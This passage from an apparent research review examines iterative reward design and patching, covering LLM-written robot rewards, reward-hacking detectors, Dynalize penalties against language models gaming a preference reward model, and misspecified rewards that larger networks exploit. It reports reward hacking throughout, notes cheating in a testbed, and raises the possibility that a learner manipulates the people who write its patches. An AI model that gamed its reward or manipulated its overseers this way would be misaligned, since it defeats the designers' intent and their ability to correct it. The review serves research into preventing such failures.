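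One reward in the key-and-door task gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. The first rule can catch this kind of fault.

Across ten seeds on that task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without any added reward, 58.3% with Haiku's first attempt and 97.6% after revision. On a harder task with a corridor, revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%, though results varied widely between seeds. Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the feedback to see which ones had helped.

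| Feedback to the model | Key and door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, list of common faults and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Scores and list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

Much of the benefit on the corridor task came from a fixed, general list of faults to avoid. The specific warnings may also have helped, but ten seeds were too few to establish this. Wang and colleagues also gave three language models the same detailed guidance from the start and compared their first rewards with their revised ones on both tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A rival method with the same budget wrote two rewards, kept the better one and revised it twice without any warnings. Its average success was higher on both tasks, but not significantly.

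A reward-hacking warning can also lower performance. In a test with only three seeds, turning it off raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms led the model to rewrite rewards that were already working.

The clearest false alarm came in tasks with two simulated robots, the runner HalfCheetah and a one-legged hopper. These tasks have no yes-or-no measure of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, while the runner's reward was around 2,000. The reward-hacking warning therefore appeared in every round, and the model kept removing useful reward terms.

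The rule could only report reward hacking, so that log is not evidence for a strong version of the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim, even though it shows hacking after every patch, as the claim predicts. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the reward is rising or falling during training. The false alarms stopped, but revised rewards still did no better than first attempts. The hopper mainly needed more training, since training for longer on its standard reward raised its score from 453 to 882, while the runs with false alarms reached 525.

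They also trained every combination of five model-written rewards and five seeds on some tasks. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success on the key-and-door task but only about 7% on the hopper, so a better reward can't help much on the hopper. These estimates are rough.

### Undoing a failed change

MLREF, Liu and colleagues' system, can undo a revision that worsens results. It stores reward terms in a shared pool, and the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite them one by one. In each round, MLREF makes three variants of the pool and trains a policy on each. It discards any variant that scores more than a set margin below the best result so far. If it discards all three, it returns to the previous pool and gives the model a report of what failed.

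Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent, which searches a branching tree of revisions, on 17 simulated tasks. All three used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and trained about 80 policies per task. On the seven tasks that the paper groups as locomotion, MLREF averaged 3.29, RF-Agent 2.63 and Eureka 2.14. On the ten manipulation tasks, MLREF averaged 0.708, RF-Agent 0.651 and Eureka 0.664. MLREF had the best result on only six of the 17 tasks, and one of its largest gains was on a cabinet task, where it scored 0.997 and RF-Agent scored 0.701.

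Liu and colleagues credit the rollback rule with keeping MLREF's progress steady. They illustrate this with a robot-hand task and a catching task, on which the other systems' scores rose and fell between rounds. But Eureka's final reward outscored MLREF's on both, by 17.1 to 11.8 on the hand task and 0.72 to 0.64 on catching. Eureka returns the best reward it has found, so a bad later round doesn't spoil the result. Liu and colleagues also didn't test MLREF with only rollback removed. Removing the whole pool lowered average performance on three tasks to 73% of the full system's, but this also removed other features.

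For unwanted behavior, the larger problem is that MLREF judges a change by its task score. In the four-behavior model, where hopping outscored walking on the original reward, a rule that reverses changes after large drops in that score could remove the patch that made the robot walk. MLREF also gives a term more weight if its value rises and falls with the task score during training, which puts a term for soft footfalls at a disadvantage if stamping works just as well. The prompt also describes "aggressive, unstable, or surprising interactions" as a possible source of success. These choices make sense for raising benchmark scores, but an engineer who wants a quiet, gentle gait would need a different test for rollback.

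An early test can also reject a good revision. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained policy, briefly trained each copy under a different reward, and compared the copies' success at a cabinet task. Early in training, the comparisons were unstable or favored a reward that helps early learning. Later, a reward closer to the actual task consistently did better. Starting briefly with the early-learning reward and then switching to the task reward gave a final success rate of 16%, compared with 2% for using the task reward throughout, though results varied widely across the eight seeds. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect on their corridor task, where test runs of 300 episodes led to 49% success and runs of 800 led to 100%, with three seeds each.

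### Classifying the revisions

These automated loops can end without anyone approving the final behavior. Eureka, the Reward Design Agent and MLREF stop after a fixed amount of searching, while Wang and colleagues' program can stop early if success is high enough. In the table below, convergence therefore means that the final policies passed each study's own test, which was reaching the goal in the grid worlds.

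None of the revisions is a documented case of displacement. This is weak evidence that displacement didn't happen, because most of these projects recorded scores after each change but not the robot's behavior.

| Revision | What followed | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka's five rounds on the package task | Humanoid throws the package, with no record of earlier behavior | Undetermined |
| Forward reward tied to both hands | Alignment rises from 0.30 to 0.68 over the whole search | Undetermined |
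| Charger reward revised after hovering | 67% success, with the failures not described | Undetermined |
| Five rounds on the basketball task | No baskets, as catching discourages throwing | Undetermined, probably a local optimum |
| Key-and-door rewards revised after warnings | 97.6% success | Convergence |
| Corridor rewards revised after warnings | 86.7% success, with wide variation between seeds | Convergence in most runs |
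| Running and hopping rewards revised after false alarms | The same warning every round | Undetermined, with no real fault identified |
| MLREF's revisions and rollbacks | Task scores only | Undetermined |

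## Measured results of repeated revision

Two studies from October 2026 measured more than task scores. One compared automated methods on simulated robots and had people watch the results. The other logged every penalty added during training, but trained language models, not robots.

### Six methods and 30 design choices

Researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh built BIRD, the benchmark used in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, because published methods use different optimizers, language models and training times. BIRD reproduces 14 methods, including Eureka and the Reward Design Agent, as different settings of one program.

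The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 tasks. In a typical search, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight rewards per round for five rounds, and the program trained a policy on each. REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards side by side, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but the Reward Design Agent beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method was consistently ahead of the rest.

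They then tested 30 design choices by adding each to existing methods, on nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model its last four turns of work
- summarizing the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by task success
- keeping each policy from the point in training when it scored highest on its own reward

None of these four choices determines which terms a reward contains. Adding an analysis of the robot's behavior to the prompt, the closest equivalent to an engineer's diagnosis, had no clear benefit. But effects varied so much between tasks that the study could have missed a small benefit.

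### Why later rounds add little

Scores rose less with each round of revision. The researchers think this is because most rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mostly adjust the weights.

Adjusting weights can be enough to fix a fault. In the four-behavior model, raising the weight on energy use replaced hopping with walking. But no set of weights can give different rewards to two behaviors that score the same on every term. If the reward lacks a necessary term and later rounds only adjust weights, the score can level off with the fault still there.

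Some tasks were also too easy for revision to matter. In a separate experiment, Eureka tried 16 rewards on each of ten robot-arm tasks, split into anything from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback helped when the first attempts had not already solved the task.

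The paper's appendix offers further evidence from a measure called EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed to compare two rewards without training a policy on either. It first removes any potential-based terms, since these don't affect which policy is best. For a move from state *s* to *s′* by action *a*, the adjusted reward is

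$$C(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If a designer adds a potential Φ, the first term gains γΦ(*s′*) and loses Φ(*s*), and the averages in brackets cancel both changes. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, and converts it to a distance:

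$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The BIRD researchers measured the distance from each round's best reward function to the benchmark's hand-written *reference reward*. On the robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods stayed about 0.2 away, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Random rewards were about 0.65 away. Over five rounds of revision, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10.

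This result only weakly supports the idea that later rounds mostly adjust weights, because it doesn't measure how much a reward changed between rounds. Two rewards that are each 0.2 from the reference could be identical or as much as 0.4 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.68. Measuring the distance between successive rounds would be a more direct test.

The analysis also can't show whether revision removed rewards for unwanted behavior. It sampled moves only from competent policies, so it missed any difference in how the reward functions score behavior such as cartwheels. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two reward functions limits how much worse one function's best policy can do under the other, but only if the sample covers the moves that both best policies make.

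### A flat score and an acceptable robot

A score has reached a *plateau* when further revision no longer raises it. A plateau differs from convergence because behavior can improve while the score stays flat, or remain unacceptable while the score is high. In Kim and colleagues' log of constraints, the speed reward barely changed while three faults disappeared, so a designer watching only that reward would have missed the improvement.

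The human study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found the opposite problem, with high scores going to behavior that few designers would accept. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally, meaning the way they expected.

The clearest failures came from a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. The reference reward multiplies scores for posture, forward speed and low control effort, but has no term for gait. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of this reward. The raters judged all 9 unnatural, and the examples shown in the study flail frantically. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so the proportion doesn't show how often training produces high scores.

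To check whether the optimizer was causing the flailing, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both received about as much reference reward as the learned policies. The reference reward is therefore high for some strange movements. But a natural walk might receive even more, which would make the flailing a local optimum.

A more worrying policy controlled a simulated assistive arm that had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward already included terms for contact force, so including a term for a fault doesn't guarantee that it is weighted heavily enough.

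Watching a video wouldn't necessarily reveal that fault. The raters' judgments of completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on the robot-arm tasks but only at 0.36 on the assistive ones, where it was often hard to see whether the tool touched its target. Claude Opus 5, which also judged clips, was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies, but on the highest-scoring policies its ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. An automated loop that relies on such a judge might stop improving because the judge can't recognize further improvement.

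Only two people rated the clips, and both were authors who knew the study's purpose. Their scores correlated at only 0.54 on the 17 clips that both rated for naturalness. The humanoid result probably doesn't depend much on personal taste, though, because the raters gave the lowest possible score in 70 of 73 naturalness ratings and were highly confident every time.

The result also doesn't apply to all the tasks. Across the whole study, raters gave 75 clips high marks for completion, and only 11 of these got very low marks for naturalness. The study doesn't show displacement either, because the raters watched individual clips rather than the same robot before and after each revision.

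### Penalties added while a language model trains

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, mostly by researchers at the health company Sword Health, tests a method called Dynalize on two tasks: replying to patients as a counselor and writing short stories. Its log records the date and wording of every penalty, details that the robot studies leave out.

The main reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. Dynalize subtracts a fixed amount for each listed fault in a response:

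$$r=r_{\text{RM}}-0.5\sum_j h_j.$$

Here *r*<sub>RM</sub> is the reward model's score, and *h_j* is 1 if a second language model finds fault *j* in the response and 0 otherwise. If two counseling replies differ by 0.5 points, the reward model predicts that a psychologist would prefer the higher-scoring one about 62% of the time. One penalty is therefore enough to outweigh a mild preference but not a strong one.

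The optimizer compares 16 responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four of them contain a fault, a 0.5-point penalty lowers those four by 0.375 points relative to the average and raises the other 12 by 0.125. If all 16 contain the fault, the average also falls by 0.5 points, so the penalty has no effect.

Every five training steps, a third language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses and may propose one new penalty. It must find the fault to be penalized in responses to at least two different prompts, and another check rejects proposals that overlap with active penalties. Dynalize drops a penalty when a sample of responses no longer contains the fault it targets. Training lasted 200 steps, so GLM 5.2 could propose at most about 40 penalties.

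### What happened to the 20 counseling faults

In the counseling task, Dynalize added 20 penalties. The most common faults included crediting patients with insights they hadn't claimed, asking several questions at once, and opening with filler such as "Okay, so". These faults became much rarer but never disappeared, and the penalties for them stayed active to the end.

Five rarer faults disappeared within a few steps of being penalized:

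- overusing dashes
- explaining why a technique works
- promising that an exercise won't be a burden
- lecturing before suggesting a tool
- repeatedly assuring patients that they needn't do an exercise perfectly

The first of these penalties was added at step 152, which left fewer than 50 steps in the run for any of the five to return.

New faults kept appearing in counseling, where Dynalize added 11 penalties in the first 100 steps and 9 in the next 100, so the list showed little sign of being complete. In creative writing, the number of new penalties fell from 11 to 4. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that patching did not converge when language models searched simulated systems of rules for loopholes.

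Some counseling penalties were in effect added again, though never under the same name. Five of the 20, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or a technique works. The model may have found new ways of lecturing that the earlier wording didn't cover, which would be a nearest unblocked strategy. GLM 5.2 may also have described the same fault again after its penalty was dropped, since the overlap check covers only active penalties.

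Only the penalty for overlong stories officially returned. Dynalize first added it at step 25, for stories with too many scenes and epilogues, and added another at step 30 for repeated confrontations. It dropped the original penalty at some point and restored it at step 45, reworded to cover repeated endings. It then added a penalty for sentimental epilogues at step 50 and one for padding a story with successive revelations at step 180.

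This sequence fits the nearest-unblocked-strategy claim better than anything in the counseling log, because each fault is another way of making a story longer. It also shows a risk in removing penalties that seem to have worked. The reward model hadn't changed, so it may still have given long stories higher scores once the penalty was gone.

The order of penalties and faults in the log doesn't show that one penalty caused the next fault, because Dynalize kept training the same model throughout. A fault might have appeared at step 150 because the model had trained for longer. The study's control run, which used the reward model without penalties, suggests that many faults arose this way. By the end of that run, more than 90% of counseling replies contained at least one of the 20 listed faults, with an average of more than four per reply. In the run with penalties, the average was below two.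 If the penalties had created most of the later faults, those faults should have been rarer in the control run.

### Counting faults that nobody has named

A fall from four listed faults per reply to fewer than two doesn't prove that replies improved, because the count includes only faults somebody has already described. If the model replaced two listed faults with three new ones, the count would fall while the replies got worse.

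Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction for Bloom, their tool for testing language models. Bloom measures how often a researcher's chosen behavior occurs, whereas an open-ended audit looks for problems nobody has specified. A patching study needs both kinds of test.

The Dynalize study partly fills this gap with external benchmarks. For counseling, a language model rated whole conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6 on qualities such as competence and ethics. For writing, it scored stories on 22 criteria, rescaled to 100. In the table below, "late" means an average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

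| Task and reward | Reward model's score, late | External score, best | External score, late | External score, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, no penalties | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Writing, no penalties | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Writing, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the external scores fell. The run with penalties had a lower reward model score but higher external scores, which fell much less and ended slightly below their best. If the model had replaced each penalized fault with an equally harmful one, the external scores should have fallen about as much in both runs.

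About half of the counseling gain came from one of the benchmark's five ratings, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66. That rating covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure, which is close to what the penalties target directly. The other four rose by an average of 0.29 points, so the benefit went beyond less formulaic replies.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so the benchmark might have missed the same problems that GLM 5.2 misses. Two other language models rated the same conversations and found gains at least as large. However, all three judges were language models, and the counseling comparison used one run with penalties and one without.

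The effect of a penalty is easier to verify when the correct outcome is known. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed where language models can cheat in a detectable way, penalties reduced cheating to below 20% of responses while the true reward kept improving. Robot behavior can only partly be verified this way, because a simulator can check whether a box reached its target but not whether a gait looks natural.

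### Building the patches into the reward model

The Dynalize researchers also tried to correct the reward model itself. They paired good, penalty-free counseling replies with replies that contained listed faults, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 training examples. They then trained a new policy on the corrected reward model alone. The policy's external score again rose and then fell.

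Running Dynalize with the corrected reward model produced 15 penalties, which the researchers describe as mostly different from the first 20. But at least six look similar to earlier penalties. These cover explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion, repeating the patient's words, offering a choice of answers and asking several questions at once.

One new fault was that some replies consisted of a single curt phrase, such as "Talk soon." Many of the original faults involved padding, so the new examples may have taught the reward model to favor brevity too strongly.

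### A patching study for robots

Dynalize's results don't transfer directly to robots. Its penalties are verbal descriptions that a language model interprets, so a small change in style may escape them more easily than a small change in behavior would escape a penalty on a physical quantity. Robot designers also know every term in their reward, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a reward model favors. Lists of robot faults might therefore be shorter, but this is a guess without the same kind of log for robots.

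A robot study could log each round of revision in the same way. It could start with a humanoid and a few reward terms, then let designers add one patch to the reward per round. The researchers would keep the robot, task, optimizer and training time fixed, and train new policies from scratch on each version of the reward, using ten random seeds.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The patch, its weight and the behavior that prompted it | Establishes the order of events |
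| Each policy's score on the original reward terms | Shows whether a new fault earns the same reward |
| Motion, contact forces and video, including unpenalized quantities | Lets researchers look for a newly named fault in earlier rounds |
| Policies retrained on the unpatched reward with new seeds | Separates the patch's effect from chance |
| Open-ended objections from outside raters | Finds faults that no term measures |

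The raters shouldn't know which round a clip came from or which behaviors the designers had penalized. They should say whether they would accept the robot's behavior and what they dislike about it before they look for faults on a list. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as convergence, such as the raters accepting at least nine of the ten seeds, so that the designers couldn't stop whenever the latest robot happened to look good. The designers would also need to keep every penalty active or record its removal as another change.

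DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance on industrial robots from Germany's accident insurers, sets separate limits on force and pressure in contact with people, based on research into pain. A sharp edge can cause high pressure with little force, so a penalty on force alone might lead a robot to press more lightly with a sharper edge. The guidance also calls for at least 1,000 measurements a second. A simulation log that records forces only when the policy issues a command, perhaps 50 times a second, could miss a brief peak.

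The computing time would be modest. BIRD's humanoid searches used about 2,200 GPU-hours to train roughly 3,700 policies, or about 0.6 GPU-hours each. Ten rounds with ten seeds, plus an equal number of control runs, would require 200 policies and about 120 GPU-hours. At one clip per policy, raters would watch 200 clips, fewer than the 257 in BIRD's human study.

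## Whether a patched reward survives a stronger optimizer or new surroundings

Patching a reward until the robot walks acceptably shows only that the reward works for one optimizer in one setting. Yudkowsky's argument implies that unwanted behavior will return when more options become available. The direct test is to keep the finished reward fixed and retrain under conditions that expand the options, such as longer training, a larger network, another algorithm, finer joint control, or different terrain and objects.

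By this stage the designer has an accepted policy to compare against, which makes it easier to check for a local optimum. Suppose longer training makes the robot skid instead of walk. If the skid scores higher than the accepted walk under the finished reward, it always did, and the earlier optimizer hadn't found it. Retraining on the unpatched reward with the same extra options would show whether the patches still make a difference.

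Moving to hardware is a weaker test than it looks, because a policy that learned in simulation and runs unchanged on a robot can't discover new ways to earn reward. It can still fail in conditions that its training left out, as Digit did when the rope pulled on it. Hardware gives the optimizer new options only if the robot keeps learning there.

### Nine flawed rewards and larger networks

Pan and colleagues tested how a stronger optimizer behaves when its reward is flawed. They wrote nine rewards with deliberate mistakes, trained agents on them in simulation, and scored the agents on a second reward that represented what the designer wanted. Their main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

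| Task | Mistake in the reward | Did larger networks do worse? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No | No |
| Highway traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Highway traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Highway traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic rules | Health cost weighted too low | No | No |
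| Pandemic rules | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* video game | Penalty on jerky flying too small | No | No |
| *Riverraid* video game | Penalty for shooting instead of game score | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

In the third case, a self-driving car has to join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the reward measures the average speed of the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. The cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

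A designer who had tested this reward only with small networks would have accepted it. Nobody had patched it, but the designer of a patched reward that has converged also knows only that the reward works with the optimizers tried so far. Stopping on the ramp is a real counterpart to the skid in the four-behavior model.

Whether larger networks lead to worse results seems to depend on the kind of mistake in the reward. They did so for only one of the four rewards that measured the right things with the wrong weights. They did so for three of the four that measured the wrong thing or left something out, and for the one that measured speed on only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a designer should worry more about a missing term than about slightly wrong weights.

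A reward can also pass one test and fail another. The *Riverraid* reward that penalized jerky flying too little held up under larger networks, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In a traffic task, giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the reward it trained on stayed about the same.

Whether the insulin result counts as a failure depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. The agents learned to reduce a patient's health risk, and the larger networks did this better by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the point of view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used the same task but treated health as the goal and saving money as the mistake.

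Pan and colleagues also tried to detect misbehavior without knowing the true reward. Their detectors compare a policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people have already approved. On the average-speed reward, two of the three detectors they report gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than a good one only 53% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The third reached 71% on that reward but only 57% on the one that measured speed near the merge. A designer who retrains with a larger network would still have to watch what it does.

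### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

A reward designed with one algorithm may work poorly with another, even if the new algorithm is no stronger. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call a reward *overfit* if it outperforms an alternative reward with the algorithm and settings used to design it, but does worse than that alternative over a wider range of algorithms and settings.

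The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should stay fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger (hungry or fed) and thirst (thirsty or not).

Among 5,196 reward functions tested on an agent that eats and drinks, some did well under one combination of discount factor, learning rate and algorithm but badly under another. A reward's rank in one setup was largely unrelated to its rank in the next. Changing the discount factor can change which behavior a reward favors. A meal six steps away counts for 94% of its full reward at a discount factor of 0.99, but less than 2% at 0.5. At the lower value, even a small reward for not being thirsty could keep the agent near the water.

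Booth and colleagues also had 30 experts choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this task, and 68% overfit their rewards. Although the task was a tiny grid, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. They tended to judge how good each situation was in itself, whereas the algorithm adds up reward over time. An expert might give a few points for being hungry but not thirsty, because that is progress toward eating, and the agent might then collect those points indefinitely.

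An overfit reward may just make a new algorithm learn badly, whereas Yudkowsky predicts that misbehavior will return. His argument better fits a reward whose highest-scoring policy isn't the one the designer wanted. If an agent trained on such a reward still does its task, training has stopped short of that policy, and a stronger optimizer might reach it. The trial and error that produced these rewards is common. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had used it to design their latest reward.

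### When the robot meets lava

New surroundings can expose a gap in a reward even if the optimizer stays the same. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer whose robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward favors short routes and dirt but has no penalty for lava, because she didn't expect the robot to meet any. A robot that follows this reward literally may drive straight through lava.

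They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, to be read in light of the places she had in mind when she wrote it. The robot assumes that she probably chose weights that lead to good behavior in training:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\; e^{\,\beta\, w^*\cdot\,\tilde\phi}$$

Here *w\** is one possible set of true weights and *w̃* is the set that Alice wrote. The list *φ̃* gives the average amount of each terrain that a robot following *w̃* crosses in training, and *β* represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible *w\**.

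The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in *φ̃* is zero, and it would be zero for any other reward that Alice might have written. The true weight on lava is therefore always multiplied by zero. The robot can infer from her choice of reward that Alice prefers dirt to grass, but true rewards that punish lava, ignore it or favor it all explain that choice equally well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step subtracts 0.1 points. The direct route takes six steps, two of them on lava, and a detour over dirt takes twelve. Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0, so the direct route scores −0.6 and the detour −1.2. Suppose also that the robot treats lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 as equally likely. Their average is 0, so if the robot plans with the average, it still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it plan for the worst plausible weight, −10. The direct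 route then scores −20.6, so the robot takes the detour.

They tested this on maps with 5% lava after training on maps with none, and the robot avoided lava much better than one that followed the reward literally. It did so even without a lava detector, with only 50 numbers describing each square. The task became much harder for both robots when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

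A robot that avoids unfamiliar things to stay safe will be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. A walking robot whose designer had patched its reward on flat floors might likewise avoid stairs.

Inverse reward design also gives little protection against a stronger optimizer. To calculate *φ̃*, the robot has to predict how a robot that follows Alice's reward behaves in training. If a stronger optimizer finds that skidding scores highest in training, the robot will infer that Alice wanted skidding, although she only saw walking. To avoid this, the robot would need a model of the weaker optimizer that Alice watched.

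*Expectation Alignment* (2024) builds on a similar observation, that people write rewards according to what they believe the agent can do. It adds a deeper objection to looking for the true reward, which is that sometimes no single reward would meet the designer's expectations under both the designer's and the agent's models of the world.

### Finding the failures sooner

Cautious planning leaves the faulty reward in place. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) instead search for environments where the reward may fail, so that the designer can correct it before deployment. They tested this on a simulated car that must reach the left lane of a three-lane highway while avoiding two other cars and two traffic cones. The car's reward has six weighted terms, including speed, control effort and distance from other cars.

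The designer starts with weights that work in one environment or a few. The program treats them as evidence, as in inverse reward design, and keeps 500 guesses at the true weights. It then considers 64 candidate environments and estimates how much the designer's next revision would narrow down the guesses:

$$f(M)=H[w]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[H[w\mid\text{revision for }M]\bigr]$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *M* is a candidate environment. If every plausible set of weights produces the same driving in *M*, the designer's revision there adds no information, so *f* is zero. *M* is most informative when plausible weights lead to different driving. The current reward often fails in such environments, although the program doesn't search for failures directly. The designer revises the weights for the chosen environment, and the search starts again.

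With simulated designers, this method led to better driving in new environments than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. He and Dragan also had 14 robotics experts design rewards over four rounds. With this method, the cars broke the fewest of seven rules, which covered faults such as collisions, speeding and leaving the road.

Crowded scenes were of limited use because they tended to repeat difficulties that earlier revisions had already solved. In one environment the program proposed, there were only two other cars on the road, and the current reward still made the car crash. The experts also disliked some driving that broke none of the seven rules, such as narrowly missing another car, so a search for broken rules alone would not have found these faults.

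However, the experiment is a limited test of new surroundings, because the other cars started within a narrower range of positions in the final test environments than in the environments available to the search. He and Dragan acknowledge that their method works best when the search covers everything the robot will meet later.

It would also be slow for walking robots. For the simple car, the program plans a drive for each of the 500 guesses in each of the 64 environments, which takes about four minutes. A walking policy can cover many terrains at once, so 500 training runs might be enough. But Rudin and colleagues needed twenty minutes to train a policy for rough terrain, and at that rate proposing one environment would take about a week on a single graphics card.

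### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong used the example of the vase-breaking robot to ask whether a machine could learn the general rule behind a series of patches. Even the first patch requires some generalization, since it has to cover white vases at any time, in any place and under any lighting. Armstrong hoped that, with enough varied examples, a system might work out prohibitions that nobody had written down, such as one against imprisoning small children. But it might instead learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

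The three vase patches fit both "don't break vases" and "don't break white, blue or red vases" equally well. A learner that prefers simple rules would choose the first, which is what the owner wants. The same preference does harm when the unwanted rule is simpler. For example, if a person gives reward by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is a very simple rule that fits all the evidence.

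He and Dragan's method does a modest version of what Armstrong wanted by combining a designer's successive revisions into one estimate of the weights behind them. It might infer that the designer minds close passes more than slow driving, but it can't infer an objection to something that none of the six terms measures. If the designer adds a term, though, the method can reinterpret all the earlier revisions with the new term included.

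Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repair method can generalize more freely because a neural network learns the correction to the reward. The training objective discourages changing the rewards of runs that the original reward ranked correctly. When the original reward ranked a pair of runs wrongly, the objective discourages raising the reward for the better run. The easiest remaining correction is to lower the reward for the worse run, and the network can extend that reduction to similar moves that weren't in its training data.

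### Training again on a repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also checked whether their repairs last by training new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, including the repaired version of the average-speed reward that had made cars block the ramp. With three new seeds per task, these policies reached near-optimal performance in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. The check matters because earlier work had found that learned rewards can fail when used to train a new policy.

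Longer training eventually made results worse only with the repaired insulin reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that it is probably best to train new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. Following this sensible advice means accepting that a repair may hold only for the optimizer it was made with.

The repaired traffic reward is the most encouraging result, since the original was so easy to exploit. But the test varied only the seeds and the length of training. Pan and colleagues found the blocked ramp by enlarging the network, so the obvious next test is to train larger networks on the repaired reward.

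The method's guarantees don't show that a repaired reward will survive an option expansion either. Under strong assumptions, once a repair stops changing the policy, the repaired reward and the true one are unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. But this holds only for a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference policy, so the theorem doesn't cover a third policy added by an option expansion.

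A small example in the paper's appendix shows how a repair can stop too soon. The flawed reward first leads the agent to a bad state. One comparison with the reference policy corrects this, and the agent moves to a state that is better than the reference but not the best. Every later comparison is consistent with the reward, so nothing prompts another correction.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues (2025) also used preferences to learn a correction to a hand-written reward, and that the correction helped in robot manipulation. When Hatgis-Kessell's group applied Cao's method to its own four tasks, Cao's method generally needed more preferences than the group's own method and was less stable.

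### Expansions in the robot records

The closest robot case is the walking reward that worked well with PPO but led to abrupt arm movements with FastTD3. The reward had apparently converged, so this fits the prediction that a finished reward may need more work after the optimizer changes.

But a different algorithm doesn't necessarily find higher-scoring behavior. If the abrupt gait scored lower than the natural one under the original reward, the case would be closer to the overfitting Booth and colleagues describe than to Yudkowsky's prediction.

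Digit's reward survived a change in training. The designers retrained the robot with longer, more varied pushes, which gave the optimizer a chance to find different behavior under the same reward, and they reported no new fault. However, they had changed the pushes to improve the robot rather than to test the reward, and they couldn't measure the robot's energy use afterwards.

Raibo's reward failed on the heavier ANYmal C, but this is weak evidence about option expansion because the optimizer hadn't found a clever new behavior on Raibo, the robot the designers had tuned the reward for.

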